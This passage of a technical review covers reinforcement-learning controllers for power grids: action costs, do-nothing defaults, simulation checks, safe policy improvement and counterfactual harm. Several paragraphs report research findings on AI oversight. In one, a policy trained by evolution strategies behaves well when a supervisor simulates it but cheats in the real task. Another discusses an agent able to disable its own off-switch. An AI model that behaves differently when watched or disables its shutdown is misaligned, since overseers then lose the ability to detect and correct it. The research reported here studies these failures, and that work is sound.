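*Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) describes a related design that needs only one learner. It adds a "lazy" action that leaves the decision to a default policy, and penalises every other action so that the learner takes over only when it matters. If the default policy always does nothing, this amounts to adding a do-nothing action and penalising all others. The default can also be an existing controller or a random policy. On Atari games with random defaults, the learner came close to the standard method DQN, and sometimes beat it, while taking control in a limited set of states. Jacq and colleagues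 see those states as a form of explanation, since they show where the default isn't good enough according to the new policy. An engineer reviewing a grid controller might find a list of those states more useful than a log of every five-minute decision.

### A last check by simulation

A grid controller can also try out an action in a simulator before sending it. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to rank 2,030 topology actions on a 118-substation grid. When the highest loading exceeds 90%, the controller goes down the ranking, simulates each action, and carries out the first that brings the loading below 90%, or does nothing if none of them would.

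The network learned by imitation. An expert program simulated every action and scored it by one minus the resulting highest loading. A conventional label would keep only the best action. Hassouna and colleagues instead spread the label over all the actions, giving each a weight proportional to

exp(score / 0.01)

These "soft labels" give an action that leaves the highest loading at 85% 2.7 times the weight of one that leaves it at 86%, and about 150 times the weight of one that leaves it at 90%. The network therefore learns that the first two actions are nearly interchangeable. The controller trained this way averaged 43.8 on the competition scale, where doing nothing scores 0, compared with 37.9 for the expert it had copied.

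The controller's rule for accepting an action looks too strict. If a line is at 108% of its capacity and the best available action would bring it down to 93%, the controller rejects the action and leaves the line overloaded. On this grid, protection disconnects a line after three overloaded steps. Hassouna and colleagues also collected no training scores in states where no action could resolve the congestion at the next step, and those are largely the states in which the controller falls back on doing nothing.

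De Jong and colleagues use a more lenient check in their "Verify" controller, which replaces the network's action with doing nothing only if the simulated loading is above 100% and higher than the present loading. They added the check because a single bad action occasionally made the network fail to complete a day. It raised the share of days completed from 96.3% to 98.9% on the full grid, and from 86.3% to 89.6% with random line outages. Each decision took about 20 times longer with the check, but the controller was still about 60 times faster than the expert that simulates every action. This is a fairly clean test of the check, since the network is the same with and without it.

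The most elaborate version is the controller that Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, built for the 2026 L2RPN challenge of the EU-funded project AI4RealNet. It has no learned policy. It generates candidate actions with engineering formulas and an optimisation program, then simulates each for two steps, or ten minutes. Let J be the estimated cost of an action over that time, made up mainly of overloads, and let F be the highest loading. If a is the cheapest candidate and 0 is doing nothing, the controller does nothing when

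J(a) ≥ J(0) − δ and F(0) < 1.20

The controller waits if no candidate beats waiting by more than δ and waiting keeps every line below 120% of its limit. If no candidate beats waiting by that margin but waiting looks dangerous, the controller takes the first fallback action that gets the grid through the simulated ten minutes. The second condition is a sensible addition because waiting can be unsafe even when the controller finds nothing better.

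The tolerance δ is only one millionth, so it only breaks ties and does not protect against errors in the estimates. Most decisions to do nothing probably come from other parts of the controller. The controller normally searches for topology actions only when the forecast loading under doing nothing is at least 130%, so the 120% branch can rarely apply. When the present loading is above 90% but the forecast is below 130%, the controller does nothing or makes a preventive change to generation or storage, apart from reconnecting lines.

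The controller completed 189 of the 208 scenarios in the final test and scored 64.39. It also completed 706 of 764 other scenarios, while a controller that always did nothing completed 152. Krame Kadurha and colleagues had tried learned components in earlier versions. A component that learned to propose actions brought no detectable gain, a learned ranking only matched the hand-designed one, and a policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before.

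Their tests also suggest how much it matters to check actions before using them. The controller uses an existing program, OptimCVXPY, which optimises generation and storage. On its own, OptimCVXPY completed 70 of the 764 scenarios, fewer than doing nothing. The full controller, which simulates proposed actions before using them, completed 706 scenarios with OptimCVXPY and 631 without it. This suggests that a program that does worse than doing nothing on its own can still be quite valuable when proposed actions are checked first, although the full controller also differs from OptimCVXPY in many other ways.

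Part of the controller's success comes from a quirk of the benchmark. The opponent cancels an attack if one of the lines it could attack in that region is already disconnected, so the controller keeps some lines out of service. Without this tactic, it completed 679 scenarios. Krame Kadurha and colleagues also note that their simulations omit unannounced outages. An action can pass a ten-minute check and still leave the grid vulnerable to a line failure an hour later.

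### The same state under different designs

Suppose the highest loading is 92% and, in simulation, rises to 96% after one step of doing nothing. The policy ranks three regroupings, A, B and C, above doing nothing, in that order. In simulation, A would lead to 97%, B to 93% and C to 89%.

| Design | How it decides | Action and next loading |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing entry in the list | Takes the policy's first choice | A, 97% |
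| Threshold of 95% on present loading | 92% is below the threshold | Nothing, 96% |
| Threshold of 95% on forecast loading | 96% is above it, so the policy chooses | A, 97% |
| Ranked list with a 90% check | Rejects A and B, accepts C | C, 89% |
| The same check, but C isn't available | Rejects A and B | Nothing, 96% |

A is harmful over this one step because waiting gives a lower loading. The threshold on present loading prevents A, but only for five minutes. At the next step the loading is 96%, so the policy is run and may well choose A. The threshold on forecast loading does worse here because it runs a bad policy five minutes earlier. If the policy were good, running it earlier would be an advantage.

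The ranked list does best in this example because the simulator is accurate. De Jong and colleagues' more lenient check would have allowed A, since 97% is still below the limit. The AI4RealNet controller wouldn't have searched for a regrouping, because the forecast was far below 130%.

### Falling back on the old policy where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) covers the case where the designer has no simulator, only a fixed set of records from an existing policy, the baseline, and wants a new policy that is unlikely to be worse. Its method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in each state in the records. If the count is below a minimum N, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with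 enough records.

In an example state, the baseline does nothing 70% of the time, chooses regrouping A 20% of the time and chooses regrouping B 10% of the time. The records contain 700 cases of doing nothing, 200 of A and 100 of B, and N is 150. Because B has fewer than N records, the new policy still chooses it 10% of the time, even if its three best outcomes were very good. The other 90% goes to doing nothing or to A, whichever has the higher estimated value. In a variant of the method, the new policy may also choose B less often than the baseline did, but not more often.

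When data are thin, the new policy falls back on whatever the baseline did, which may have been to act. An operator who wants it to do nothing in those cases needs a baseline that mostly did nothing. But the records must also include some trials of other actions. If the baseline always did nothing, every other action has a count of zero, and the new policy will never do anything else.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most a stated amount. They also give a formula for how many records of each action in each state are needed to ensure that the policy that looks best in the data is safe to within a chosen tolerance. In a toy world with 25 squares, four moves, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.95, total rewards lie between −20 and 20. For a tolerance of 1 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 33 million records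 of each move in each square. Because the guarantee needs so much data, designers tune N in practice. With tuned values, SPIBB outperformed existing methods on randomly generated problems, both on average and in the worst runs. The variant that may cut back on B has no guarantee, but it was even safer in most of these tests.

SPIBB also needs the probability of each action under the baseline policy as an input, and nobody has those probabilities for human operators. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends the safety bounds to baselines estimated from the records, for problems with a finite number of states. A real grid has far too many states to count visits to each one, so a designer would have to decide which states are similar enough to count together.

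### What the policy learns when something overrides it

During training, a simulation check or a safety rule can replace the policy's action with doing nothing. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that what the policy then learns depends on the algorithm and on whether the training record contains the policy's original action or the replacement.

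Suppose a filter always blocks a harmful regrouping, and the record shows the do-nothing action that ran instead. Q-learning then updates its value for doing nothing. Its formula also assumes that the policy can freely pick the best action at the next step. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning learns the right values for a grid without the filter and keeps proposing whatever would be best there. Their proof requires every action to run in every state again and again. A filter that always blocks the regrouping breaks this condition, so the policy may never learn that the regrouping is harmful and may propose it indefinitely.

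If the training record shows the proposed action rather than the do-nothing action that replaced it, the policy learns as if the filter were part of the grid. A blocked regrouping gets the same value as doing nothing, because the filter substituted doing nothing each time, so the policy doesn't learn to avoid it. If an engineer removes the filter after training, nothing stops the policy from carrying out the regrouping.

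Other algorithms adapt to being overridden. Sarsa is similar to Q-learning, but it updates towards the value of an actual next action rather than the best one. If it uses the action that was really executed, it takes future overrides into account and favours states where overrides reduce its reward less. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and keep those with the highest total reward, adapt fully. In one test, a supervisor simulated the policy and aborted the real task if the policy cheated in the simulation. Q-learning cheated in both and lost its reward each time. Sarsa avoided the real task. Evolution strategies behaved well in the simulation and cheated in the real task. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning's result arguably the best of these, despite its low reward, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong.

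The grid controllers above mostly avoid the problem. The policy proposes nothing below an activation threshold, so there is nothing to override. LICRA leaves blocked proposals out of π's memory. De Jong, Hassouna and their colleagues added their checks after the network had finished learning from an expert. A policy trained without the check may still give its top ranks to actions that the check will reject, as with A and B in the example.

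One remedy is to add a penalty whenever a proposed action is rejected for breaking the constraints, as *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (2025) does. This pushes the policy towards actions that will pass the check, and the best policy that respects the constraints remains optimal. However, if the penalty is too large compared with the reward, the policy can become very conservative and collect little reward. On a grid where doing nothing always passes the check, such a policy could end up always proposing to do nothing.

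## How large should the cost of acting be?

An action cost is an amount that the designer subtracts from the reward or score each time the controller does anything other than nothing. It can account for real spending on fuel, wear and market payments, break exact ties in favour of doing nothing, or guard against errors in the controller's estimates. No single amount can serve all three purposes. In the worked example below, which uses invented prices, real spending is 2,000 euros per action, breaking a tie takes one euro, and guarding against errors takes about 350,000 euros.

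### The real bill

Serré and colleagues explain that a controller's cost in L2RPN includes the energy that the lines lose as heat, at the current price of electricity. The cost also includes changes in generation at market prices and battery use at a fixed price per megawatt-hour. If the grid blacks out before the scenario ends, all the electricity that customers were still due to receive is added to the cost. Topology actions are free, so minimising this cost does not discourage pointless ones unless they raise the losses.

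Grid companies see the relative prices similarly. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper on the company's 2023 competition entry, describes redispatch, storage, and cutting back wind or solar output as very costly. Artelys' controller therefore checks whether the grid needs any intervention, then looks for a topology action, and uses redispatch only if the topology action isn't enough.

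Free switching is a simplification. *Design and implementation of an environment* (Lerousseau, 2018) described an earlier simulator, built for RTE's planned challenge, whose reward included an action cost. The cost was the same for disconnecting a line, reconnecting a line and regrouping a substation, on the grounds that specialised teams have to do the work by hand on site. Where operators switch remotely, most of that labour is unnecessary, but the equipment still wears. If a breaker costs 100,000 euros and lasts 20,000 operations, in line with the "tens of thousands" that Han and colleagues mention, each operation costs five euros in wear.

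Lerousseau's reward also penalizes distance from the reference grid, measured as the number of local changes needed to return to it. This penalty applies at every step, including steps on which the controller does nothing. If the penalty is c for each change and d for each step spent one change away from the reference, regrouping a substation for an hour (12 steps) and then putting it back incurs a total penalty of 2c + 12d. The distance penalty gives the controller a reason to return to the reference grid, which a penalty on actions alone would discourage.

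Redispatch similarly incurs a cost for as long as an order stands. Krame Kadurha and colleagues include standing redispatch in the cost their planner minimises, but only while the highest line loading is below 90%, so that it can't discourage redispatch in an emergency. They always include curtailment (cutting back wind and solar), but give it very little weight. Curtailing every wind and solar plant on the grid adds 0.05 to the cost, while a single line at 105% loading adds at least 0.5.

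The shape of the cost matters as well as its size. Mguni and colleagues, whose LICRA method learns when to act, use a fixed part plus a part that grows with the action. In their driving test an acceleration of a costs K + a². Suppose each unit of acceleration is worth b to the driver. The best acceleration is then b/2, its net value is b²/4 − K, and acting is worthwhile only if

b > 2√K

With K = 0.25, the driver acts only when b is above 1, and then accelerates by at least 0.5. With K = 0, the driver makes an adjustment whenever b is above zero, however slightly. The fixed part, K, therefore produces the do-nothing steps. L2RPN's charge for redispatch has no fixed part, so a controller can send tiny orders every five minutes with almost no charge.

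### How the competitions turn the bill into a score

Marot and colleagues set four points on the scoring scale for the 2020 competition: −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing nothing, 80 for completing the scenario, and 100 for completing it with operating costs a further 20% lower.

Later papers describe the upper end differently. Hassouna and colleagues also give a score of 80 for completing every episode, but for 100 they say only that the controller must minimise energy losses and operating costs as well. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) gives the saving needed for 100 as 80% in the text and 20% in a figure caption. The original 20% is almost certainly right, because the 2023 scoring code (Grid2Op, 2023) sets its minimum-losses ratio to 0.8, which is a saving of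 20%.

A controller can also complete the week-long scenario and score less than 80 if it uses a lot of expensive redispatch. Krame Kadurha and colleagues define 80 as the result of an agent that only reconnects lines. The original scoring code in Grid2Op computes its reference runs, including that agent's and the do-nothing agent's, on a grid where overloads never disconnect anything.

A controller that completes a whole scenario without a blackout can still score 0. In the forum thread *0 Score Issue*, djmax008 (2020) asked why a controller that had done this got −0.0. One of the organisers replied that doing nothing would also have completed that scenario, and that the controller hadn't reduced the losses. A score of 0 can mean a blackout in a hard week or a good result in an easy one, so an average over scenarios is a poor measure of how often the grid survived.

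The scale also changes how much an action lowers the score. Suppose that in one scenario the do-nothing agent scores 0 points with a cost of 11 million euros, mostly from a blackout, while a cost of 1 million earns 80 points and a cost of 0.8 million earns 100. If the score is linear between these values, a controller loses a point for every 125,000 euros of added cost below 80 points, but for every 10,000 euros above 80. A redispatch order for 2,000 euros therefore lowers the score by 0.016 points for a controller below 80 and by 0.2 points for one above it.

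In the 2026 challenge, Krame Kadurha and colleagues report, the score for a scenario is

0.8 × operation score + 0.2 × low-carbon score

Each part of the score runs from −100 to 100, and the renewables part rises with the share of available renewable energy that the grid uses. Only the operation part is fixed at 0 for doing nothing, so a do-nothing agent's total needn't be 0. In 2023 the weights were 0.6 for operation, 0.15 for renewables and 0.25 for warning the operator of trouble. A point on renewables therefore counted a quarter as much as a point on operation in both years. If the two years' renewables scores measure the same thing, the relative penalty for curtailment hasn't changed much.

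Competitors may train on any reward they like. In the code for the operating cost, Grid2Op's developers warn against training an agent on it directly, because it is a cost to be minimised and isn't scaled. They point to another reward as the closest substitute. The designer of a learned controller therefore still has to choose an action cost.

### The break-even rule

Let p₀ be the probability of a blackout if the controller does nothing and p₁ the probability if it acts. Let C be the cost of the action and B the cost of a blackout. Doing nothing costs p₀B on average, and acting costs C + p₁B. Acting is cheaper when

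p₀ − p₁ > C / B

The action has to reduce the probability of a blackout by more than its cost divided by the cost of a blackout. If the action also changes energy losses, the designer can add that change to C.

Suppose the controller can raise one power station's output by 50 MW for an hour at an extra 40 euros per megawatt-hour, or 2,000 euros in total, and a blackout costs 10 million euros. The action pays for itself if it cuts the probability of a blackout by more than 2,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%.

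This threshold is low because a blackout is expensive, and the cost of a blackout, B, is the harder of the two numbers to estimate. The L2RPN cost function values undelivered electricity at the market price, which is surely less than what a blackout costs a hospital or a factory. A designer who uses the market price will set B too low, and the controller will act too rarely.

The L2RPN cost of a blackout also shrinks as the week goes on, because less electricity remains to be supplied. With a demand of 3,000 MW and a price of 50 euros per megawatt-hour, a blackout costs about 25 million euros at the start of the week and 150,000 euros one hour before the end. To justify its cost, the same 2,000-euro action must cut the risk of a blackout by 0.008 percentage points at the start and by 1.3 points in the final hour. A controller that has learned this cost perfectly would therefore take more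 chances near the end of the week, which no real operator wants.

### When the estimate is worse than the price

The rule above assumes that the controller knows p₀ and p₁. If its estimate of each action's effect on blackout risk instead has a standard error of one percentage point, that error is 50 times the break-even threshold. Among 200 useless actions, at least one will almost certainly appear to reduce the risk enough to justify spending 2,000 euros.

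In that situation, a margin of 3.5 standard errors, or 3.5 percentage points, kept needless actions to about 5%. A penalty would have to be 3.5% of 10 million euros, or 350,000 euros per action, to have the same effect.

| Purpose of the penalty | Penalty per action | Fall in blackout probability needed before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Break an exact tie | 1 euro | 0.00001 percentage points |
| Pass on the bill | 2,000 euros | 0.02 percentage points |
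| Guard against a one-point standard error | 350,000 euros | 3.5 percentage points |

A penalty of 350,000 euros would block an action that truly cuts the risk by three points about seven times in ten, even though that action is worth 300,000 euros, 150 times its cost. The 350,000 figure is also optimistic, because it assumes independent errors and an exact estimate for doing nothing. If that estimate is as noisy as the others, the penalty rises to about 450,000 euros.

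A better value for B doesn't help here. If the designer decides that a blackout costs 20 million euros, the break-even threshold halves, but the controller's error is still one percentage point. The guard is still 3.5 points, which doubles in money to 700,000 euros. A penalty that covers both the bill and the error at one value of B will be wrong at another, because the bill is a sum of money and the error is a probability.

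Better estimates help, within limits. If the true risk is about 1%, a hundred simulated runs of an action give a standard error of roughly one percentage point. Bringing 3.5 standard errors down to the 0.02-point threshold would take about three million runs of every action. The designer can reduce that number by simulating the action and the wait under the same weather and demand, because errors that affect both then cancel. Even so, a controller with five minutes to decide won't get near 0.02 points, and the margin for estimation error will usually be far larger than the actual expense of acting.

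### Putting the guard into the training reward

If the designer accepts the 350,000 euros and subtracts it from the reward during training, the penalty applies to every action and adds up. If surviving a storm takes 29 switching actions, the penalties total 10.15 million euros, more than the cost of a blackout, so the best policy under this reward allows the blackout. With the true price of 2,000 euros, the week's penalties can't exceed the cost of a blackout, since one action at each of the 2,016 steps in a week would cost only about 4 million euros.

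A large penalty can also stop the learner from finding out what its actions do. Early in training, most actions are bad because the policy picks them almost at random. Each one brings a penalty and little benefit, so the algorithm lowers the probability of acting in general. Good actions become rarer along with bad ones, leaving the learner with too little experience to tell them apart.

Penalties for acting can greatly reduce how often the learner tries each action. A policy that picks evenly among 200 actions and doing nothing tries each action about once every 17 hours of simulated time. If penalties push it to act on only 1% of steps, it tries each action about once every 69 days, and few of those trials will come when a line is overloaded and the action might help. A regrouping that only helps in combination with another is even harder to discover, because the learner incurs two penalties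 before it sees any benefit.

Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues warn that if the reward is heavily negative, the agent may learn to crash the grid early, because a blackout ends the episode and stops further losses. They recommend a reward that is mostly positive and never very negative. Another L2RPN team had a similar worry. According to van der Sar and colleagues, its documentation describes a floor of −10 on a penalty to avoid "fear", although the code doesn't match this description.

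High action costs don't always ruin learning. In one of Mguni and colleagues' tests, a car slows down unless the driver accelerates, and the penalty for driving too slowly differs between three zones of the road. As they raised the fixed cost of accelerating, LICRA let the car go too slowly in the zones with lower penalties and kept up its speed in the zone with the highest, which is how a sensible controller should respond. But the test has one lane and one kind of action, and a controller can learn what accelerating does much faster than it can learn what 200 regroupings do.

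A designer who wants a large penalty could start training with a small one and raise it gradually, so that the learner first gathers data on the effects of its actions. This deals with the lack of data but not with the problem of the storm that takes 29 actions.

### Paying the controller to do nothing

The designer can also add a bonus for each do-nothing step instead of penalizing the steps where the controller acts. Van der Sar and colleagues collected several reward functions, including one for an entry called LJNAgent-2024 that adds a bonus of 4.0 whenever the controller does nothing. The rest of that reward is 2 − ρ when the highest line loading, ρ, is below 0.95 and 2 − 2ρ otherwise, and an illegal action or a blackout scores −10.

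A bonus of 4.0 for doing nothing is very large on this scale. With a line at 150% of its limit, doing nothing earns 2 − 3 + 4 = 3, while an action that brings the highest loading down to 50% earns 1.5. Doing nothing earns more on the current step than any possible action until a line reaches twice its limit, when protection disconnects it immediately.

The prospect of losing future reward can still make the controller act. Suppose it makes a decision at every step, the loading is usually around 90%, and the discount factor is 0.99. Each quiet step earns 1.1 plus the bonus of 4, or 5.1, so the total discounted future reward is about 510. A blackout forfeits that and adds a penalty of 10. By the break-even rule, giving up the bonus is worthwhile if the action cuts the probability of a blackout by more than 4/520, or about 0.8 percentage points. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future reward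 is only 51 and the threshold rises to 6.6 percentage points, so LJNAgent's bonus can't be judged without knowing its discount factor.

A bonus of 4 for waiting and a penalty of 4 for acting have different effects, even though both put a gap of 4 between the two choices. They would be equivalent if every episode had the same length, but a blackout ends the episode, and only the bonus makes each further step more valuable. With the penalty, a quiet step earns only 1.1, the future is worth 110, and the threshold is 4/120, or 3.3 percentage points, four times as high as with the bonus. If the grid needs an action at every step for a while, each step earns 1.1 − 4 = −2.9, and after four such steps the controller has lost more than the 10 points it would lose in a blackout. The bonus is safer because it never makes survival unattractive.

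Neither number carries over to other designs. Binbinchen-2020 and Curriculum-2023, two other entries in the survey, used the same reward for line loading as LJNAgent but set the blackout penalty at −300 and −10 respectively. Copying an action cost from one to the other could change the break-even threshold considerably.

### Applying a margin when the controller decides

A margin does not change the training reward. The controller learns the values of acting and waiting with only the actual costs subtracted, and the designer applies the margin m afterwards, when the controller compares those values.

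This makes the margin easy to retune. If the controller acts too often, an engineer can raise m, and the change takes effect at the next step. The engineer can also replay last month's grid data with several values of m and count how many times the controller would have acted under each. With a training penalty c, the learner has to train again for each new value of c before the engineer can do either. Every learned value equals the expected reward minus c times the expected number of actions, including all later ones (discounted in the same way as rewards), so changing c changes those values and also which later actions are best.

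The designer can also set each action's margin in proportion to its standard error, so that rarely tried regroupings face a larger one.

Besides its tie-breaking tolerance, Krame Kadurha and colleagues' planner sets separate margins for some kinds of action. A redispatch plan must lower the highest line loading by at least 0.01 percentage points compared with doing nothing. For regroupings, the planner first searches those that have already relieved stressed grids in simulation, then runs a second search over improvised ones. It accepts the second search's result only if it lowers the highest loading by at least seven percentage points more than the first search's choice. Demanding more of the improvised regroupings seems reasonable, since those in the first search have already worked in simulation.

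A margin requires estimated values to compare. A policy network that outputs only a probability for each action doesn't provide them, and an action with a probability of 60% isn't necessarily worth much more than one with 30%. With such a network, the designer has to train a separate model to estimate the values or use a simulator.

With five-minute steps, a margin m can also keep blocking an action after the total loss from waiting has exceeded m. Q(s, 0) is the value of waiting for one step and then doing whatever is best, including acting. If acting now rather than in five minutes reduces the risk of a blackout by 0.1 percentage points, the gap is worth 10,000 euros, and a margin of 350,000 euros blocks the action. Five minutes later, the same comparison blocks it again. After three hours, waiting has lost 360,000 euros, although the gap at each step was far below m.

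The remedy is to compare acting with a longer wait. Krame Kadurha and colleagues use ten-minute simulations to compare acting once and then doing nothing with doing nothing throughout. When a line is already overloaded and the chosen action wouldn't keep the grid running for 40 simulated minutes, the planner looks for a topology action that would keep it running longer than either the chosen action or doing nothing. Endless short delays can't defeat a margin on such a comparison, though the comparison will miss benefits that arrive after the simulation ends.

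For these reasons, it seems best to set the cost of acting in training to the action's actual cost, and to guard against errors by requiring the action's predicted advantage over doing nothing to exceed a margin. Adding a fraction of a euro to the cost is enough to break ties in favor of doing nothing.

### Limiting the number of actions

A cap on the number of actions implies a cost of acting, even though it doesn't set one explicitly. If a controller may act three times a day, using one of those actions now means not having it later. The implied cost of the first action is how much more the rest of the day is worth with three actions left than with two. This cost is high on a stormy morning and falls as the day goes on. At five minutes to midnight an unused action is worth nothing, so the cap no longer discourages acting, and the controller may well switch something because of a bad estimate.

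A cap suits costs that depend on the count, such as breaker wear or a maintenance crew's workload. It doesn't suit estimation error, since the controller can use its three actions on mistakes and have none left for the emergency. The 2026 challenge instead sets limits for each five-minute step. In each region of the grid, the controller may regroup one substation and switch one line per step, which prevents large simultaneous changes without using up a daily allowance.

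In the version of LICRA with a limited number of actions, the large penalty for exceeding the limit recurs at every later step. Mguni and colleagues prove that the best policy never exceeds the limit. An imperfect policy might, and its reward would then no longer depend on the state of the grid. If a blackout ends the episode, it would even increase the controller's total reward by stopping the penalties. On a grid it would be safer to block further actions outright or pass the decision to an operator.

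### Constraining harmful actions only

Penalties, bonuses, margins and caps all discourage good actions along with bad ones. A constraint can be more selective because the designer can maximize reward while limiting a specific quantity, such as the expected number of harmful interventions per week. A common way to train such a policy is to subtract the harm multiplied by a factor λ from the reward, raising λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it while the policy is within it. A harmless action then incurs only its actual operating cost, and the designer chooses how much harm to tolerate while training sets the size of the penalty.

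The limit has to be on the number of harmful actions, not their share. If at most 1% of actions may be harmful, a controller can meet the limit by adding 99 pointless but harmless switches for each harmful action.

Training with constraints can be hard. In Mguni and colleagues' driving and spacecraft tests, LICRA beat two standard methods for constrained learning, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. But those tests penalized every action without singling out harmful ones, so they are weak evidence about this kind of constraint.

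The larger difficulty is measuring the harm. An action is harmful only if the grid would have done better without it, and nobody can observe that once the controller has acted. A simulator can run the same scenario with and without the action. On a real grid, someone has to estimate what would have happened without it, and any error in that estimate carries over into λ.

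## How can one tell that an intervention did harm?

An intervention did harm if the outcome was worse than it would have been had the controller done nothing. Measuring harm therefore requires both outcomes for the same period, but on a real grid one can observe only the outcome of the action that was taken.

### What an average leaves out

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparison into a formula. Let U(a) be how well things turn out under an action, and U(0) how well they would have turned out under a default, here doing nothing, with the same weather and the same demand. Then

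harm = average of max{0, U(0) − U(a)}

benefit = average of max{0, U(a) − U(0)}

The average gain from acting equals the benefit minus the harm. An average gain of 30 could therefore come from a benefit of 30 and no harm, or from a benefit of 40 and a harm of 10.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. A second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but half of those killed by the second treatment would have lived without it. The table applies the same numbers to two imaginary controllers over 100 difficult evenings, on 50 of which the grid would black out if the controller did nothing.

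| If the controller does nothing | If it acts | Verdict | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid survives | Grid survives | No difference | 50 | 40 |
| Grid survives | Blackout | Harmed | 0 | 10 |
| Blackout | Grid survives | Rescued | 30 | 40 |
| Blackout | Blackout | Lost either way | 20 | 10 |

Both controllers cut the number of blackouts from 50 to 20, so their averages are the same, but B caused ten of its 20 blackouts on evenings when the grid would have been fine if B had done nothing. A check that stopped B from acting on those ten evenings would halve its blackouts, while no such check would improve A.

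Whether causing a blackout is worse than failing to prevent one is a separate question, since customers lose power in both cases. A controller that maximises the average scores them equally. Richens and colleagues let the designer subtract λ times the harm from the score, so any λ above zero gives A the higher score. Harm can sometimes be reduced while giving up little benefit. In their model of a psychiatric drug, a slightly lower dose removed 90% of the harm and only 2% of the improvement.

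Aversion to harm is different from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, an assistant manages a volatile $80 investment and can add a guaranteed $10 to the return. A risk-averse assistant, whose objective subtracts a multiple of the variance, never adds the $10 and instead shrinks or cancels the investment, because its objective doesn't distinguish losses it caused from losses the market caused. A grid controller with that kind of objective might intervene heavily to reduce variation caused by the weather.

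Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that ranking options by counting harmed cases can produce a circle. They construct three options for tuberculosis patients with equal average results. Strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm when compared with no treatment, and so do weak antibiotics when compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment. They recommend comparing average results instead.

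The circle arises only if the baseline changes from one comparison to the next. If an engineer always compares with doing nothing, each action has a single harm figure, and actions can be ranked by those figures without forming a circle. The objection does apply to an engineer who checks each new version of a controller only against the previous version. After two such upgrades, the controller could be worse than doing nothing on most evenings.

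### Harm as a limit during training

*Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) trains simulated vehicles under a limit on harm. If a collision is unavoidable from some starting positions, a penalty that rises until the limit is met will keep rising and destabilise the training. The paper therefore penalises only the damage beyond what a default policy would have caused. The default is hard braking, a sensible choice because a vehicle that receives no new command may keep moving.

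They also tried a looser limit, under which the learned policy may do no more damage than braking on average. Suppose braking leads to a crash in 20 of 100 runs, and the learned policy crashes in 20 of the others. The averages match, so the policy passes, although it crashed 20 times where braking would have been safe. The harm limit detects those 20 crashes because it replays each situation under the default, with the same road friction and random disturbances.

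In a tractor-trailer parking task, the policy trained under the harm limit did harm in 11% of runs, compared with 23% for the policy trained under the limit on averages. It also parked safely more often (93% against 79%, counting only starting positions from which braking was safe). On a rover course, the harm rates were closer, at 5% and 6%. The policy trained to reduce harm has an advantage when harm is the measure, so its higher success rate is probably more convincing. The replays added 5% to the training time for the rover and 25% for the trailer.

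### Never acting, or skipping one action

"Had the controller done nothing" can mean that it never acted that day, or that it skipped only its latest action. Research on side effects, which tries to keep AI systems from needlessly disrupting their surroundings, has tested both. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) call them the inaction baseline and the stepwise inaction baseline in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*.

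In one test, a vase on a conveyor belt is about to fall off the end and break. The agent receives a reward for taking it off the belt and a penalty for any difference between the world and a baseline, which is how the world would be if the agent had never acted. In that baseline the vase breaks, so the penalty continues for as long as the vase stays whole. The agent learns to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. With several penalties that used this baseline, the agent scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. When the baseline was changed to how the world would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action, the penalty applied once, at the rescue, and the agent left the vase safely off the belt.

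Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, found the same with a different penalty, which measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing at that step. An agent with this penalty passed all five of their tests. When they switched the baseline to never having acted, the agent failed only the vase test.

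On a grid, the choice can change the verdict on a whole day.

| What happened | Compared with never acting | Compared with skipping one action |
|---|---|---|
| The controller opens a line at 14:00, which would lead to a blackout, and closes it at 15:00 | No difference | The 15:00 action is a rescue |
| It prevents a blackout at 14:00, then causes one with a bad switch at 17:00 | Lost either way | The 17:00 action is harmful |
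| It opens a line at 14:00 and does nothing more; the grid blacks out at 16:00 | Harmed | The 14:00 action is harmful, if the comparison runs until 16:00 |

Judging one action at a time gives a controller credit for getting the grid out of trouble that the controller caused. Comparing the controller's results over a whole day with those of never acting hides every mistake that follows a successful rescue, because without any action the day would have ended in a blackout.

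The comparison also has to run long enough. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can disable its own off-switch. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so a one-step comparison shows almost no difference between disabling and waiting. With their discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1 when it should be 250. To fix this, they simulate further steps of doing nothing after each choice and compare the outcomes.

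*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) shows that even comparing each action with doing nothing at that step can fail. In its example, a car accelerates towards a red light while a pedestrian is crossing. If the car then does nothing, it will run the pedestrian over. The stepwise comparison penalizes the car for the accident when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later, and does not penalize it for failing to brake. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the car had never set off gives it a reason to stop. Vika therefore favours that baseline and relies on the task reward to keep the agent from putting the vase back.

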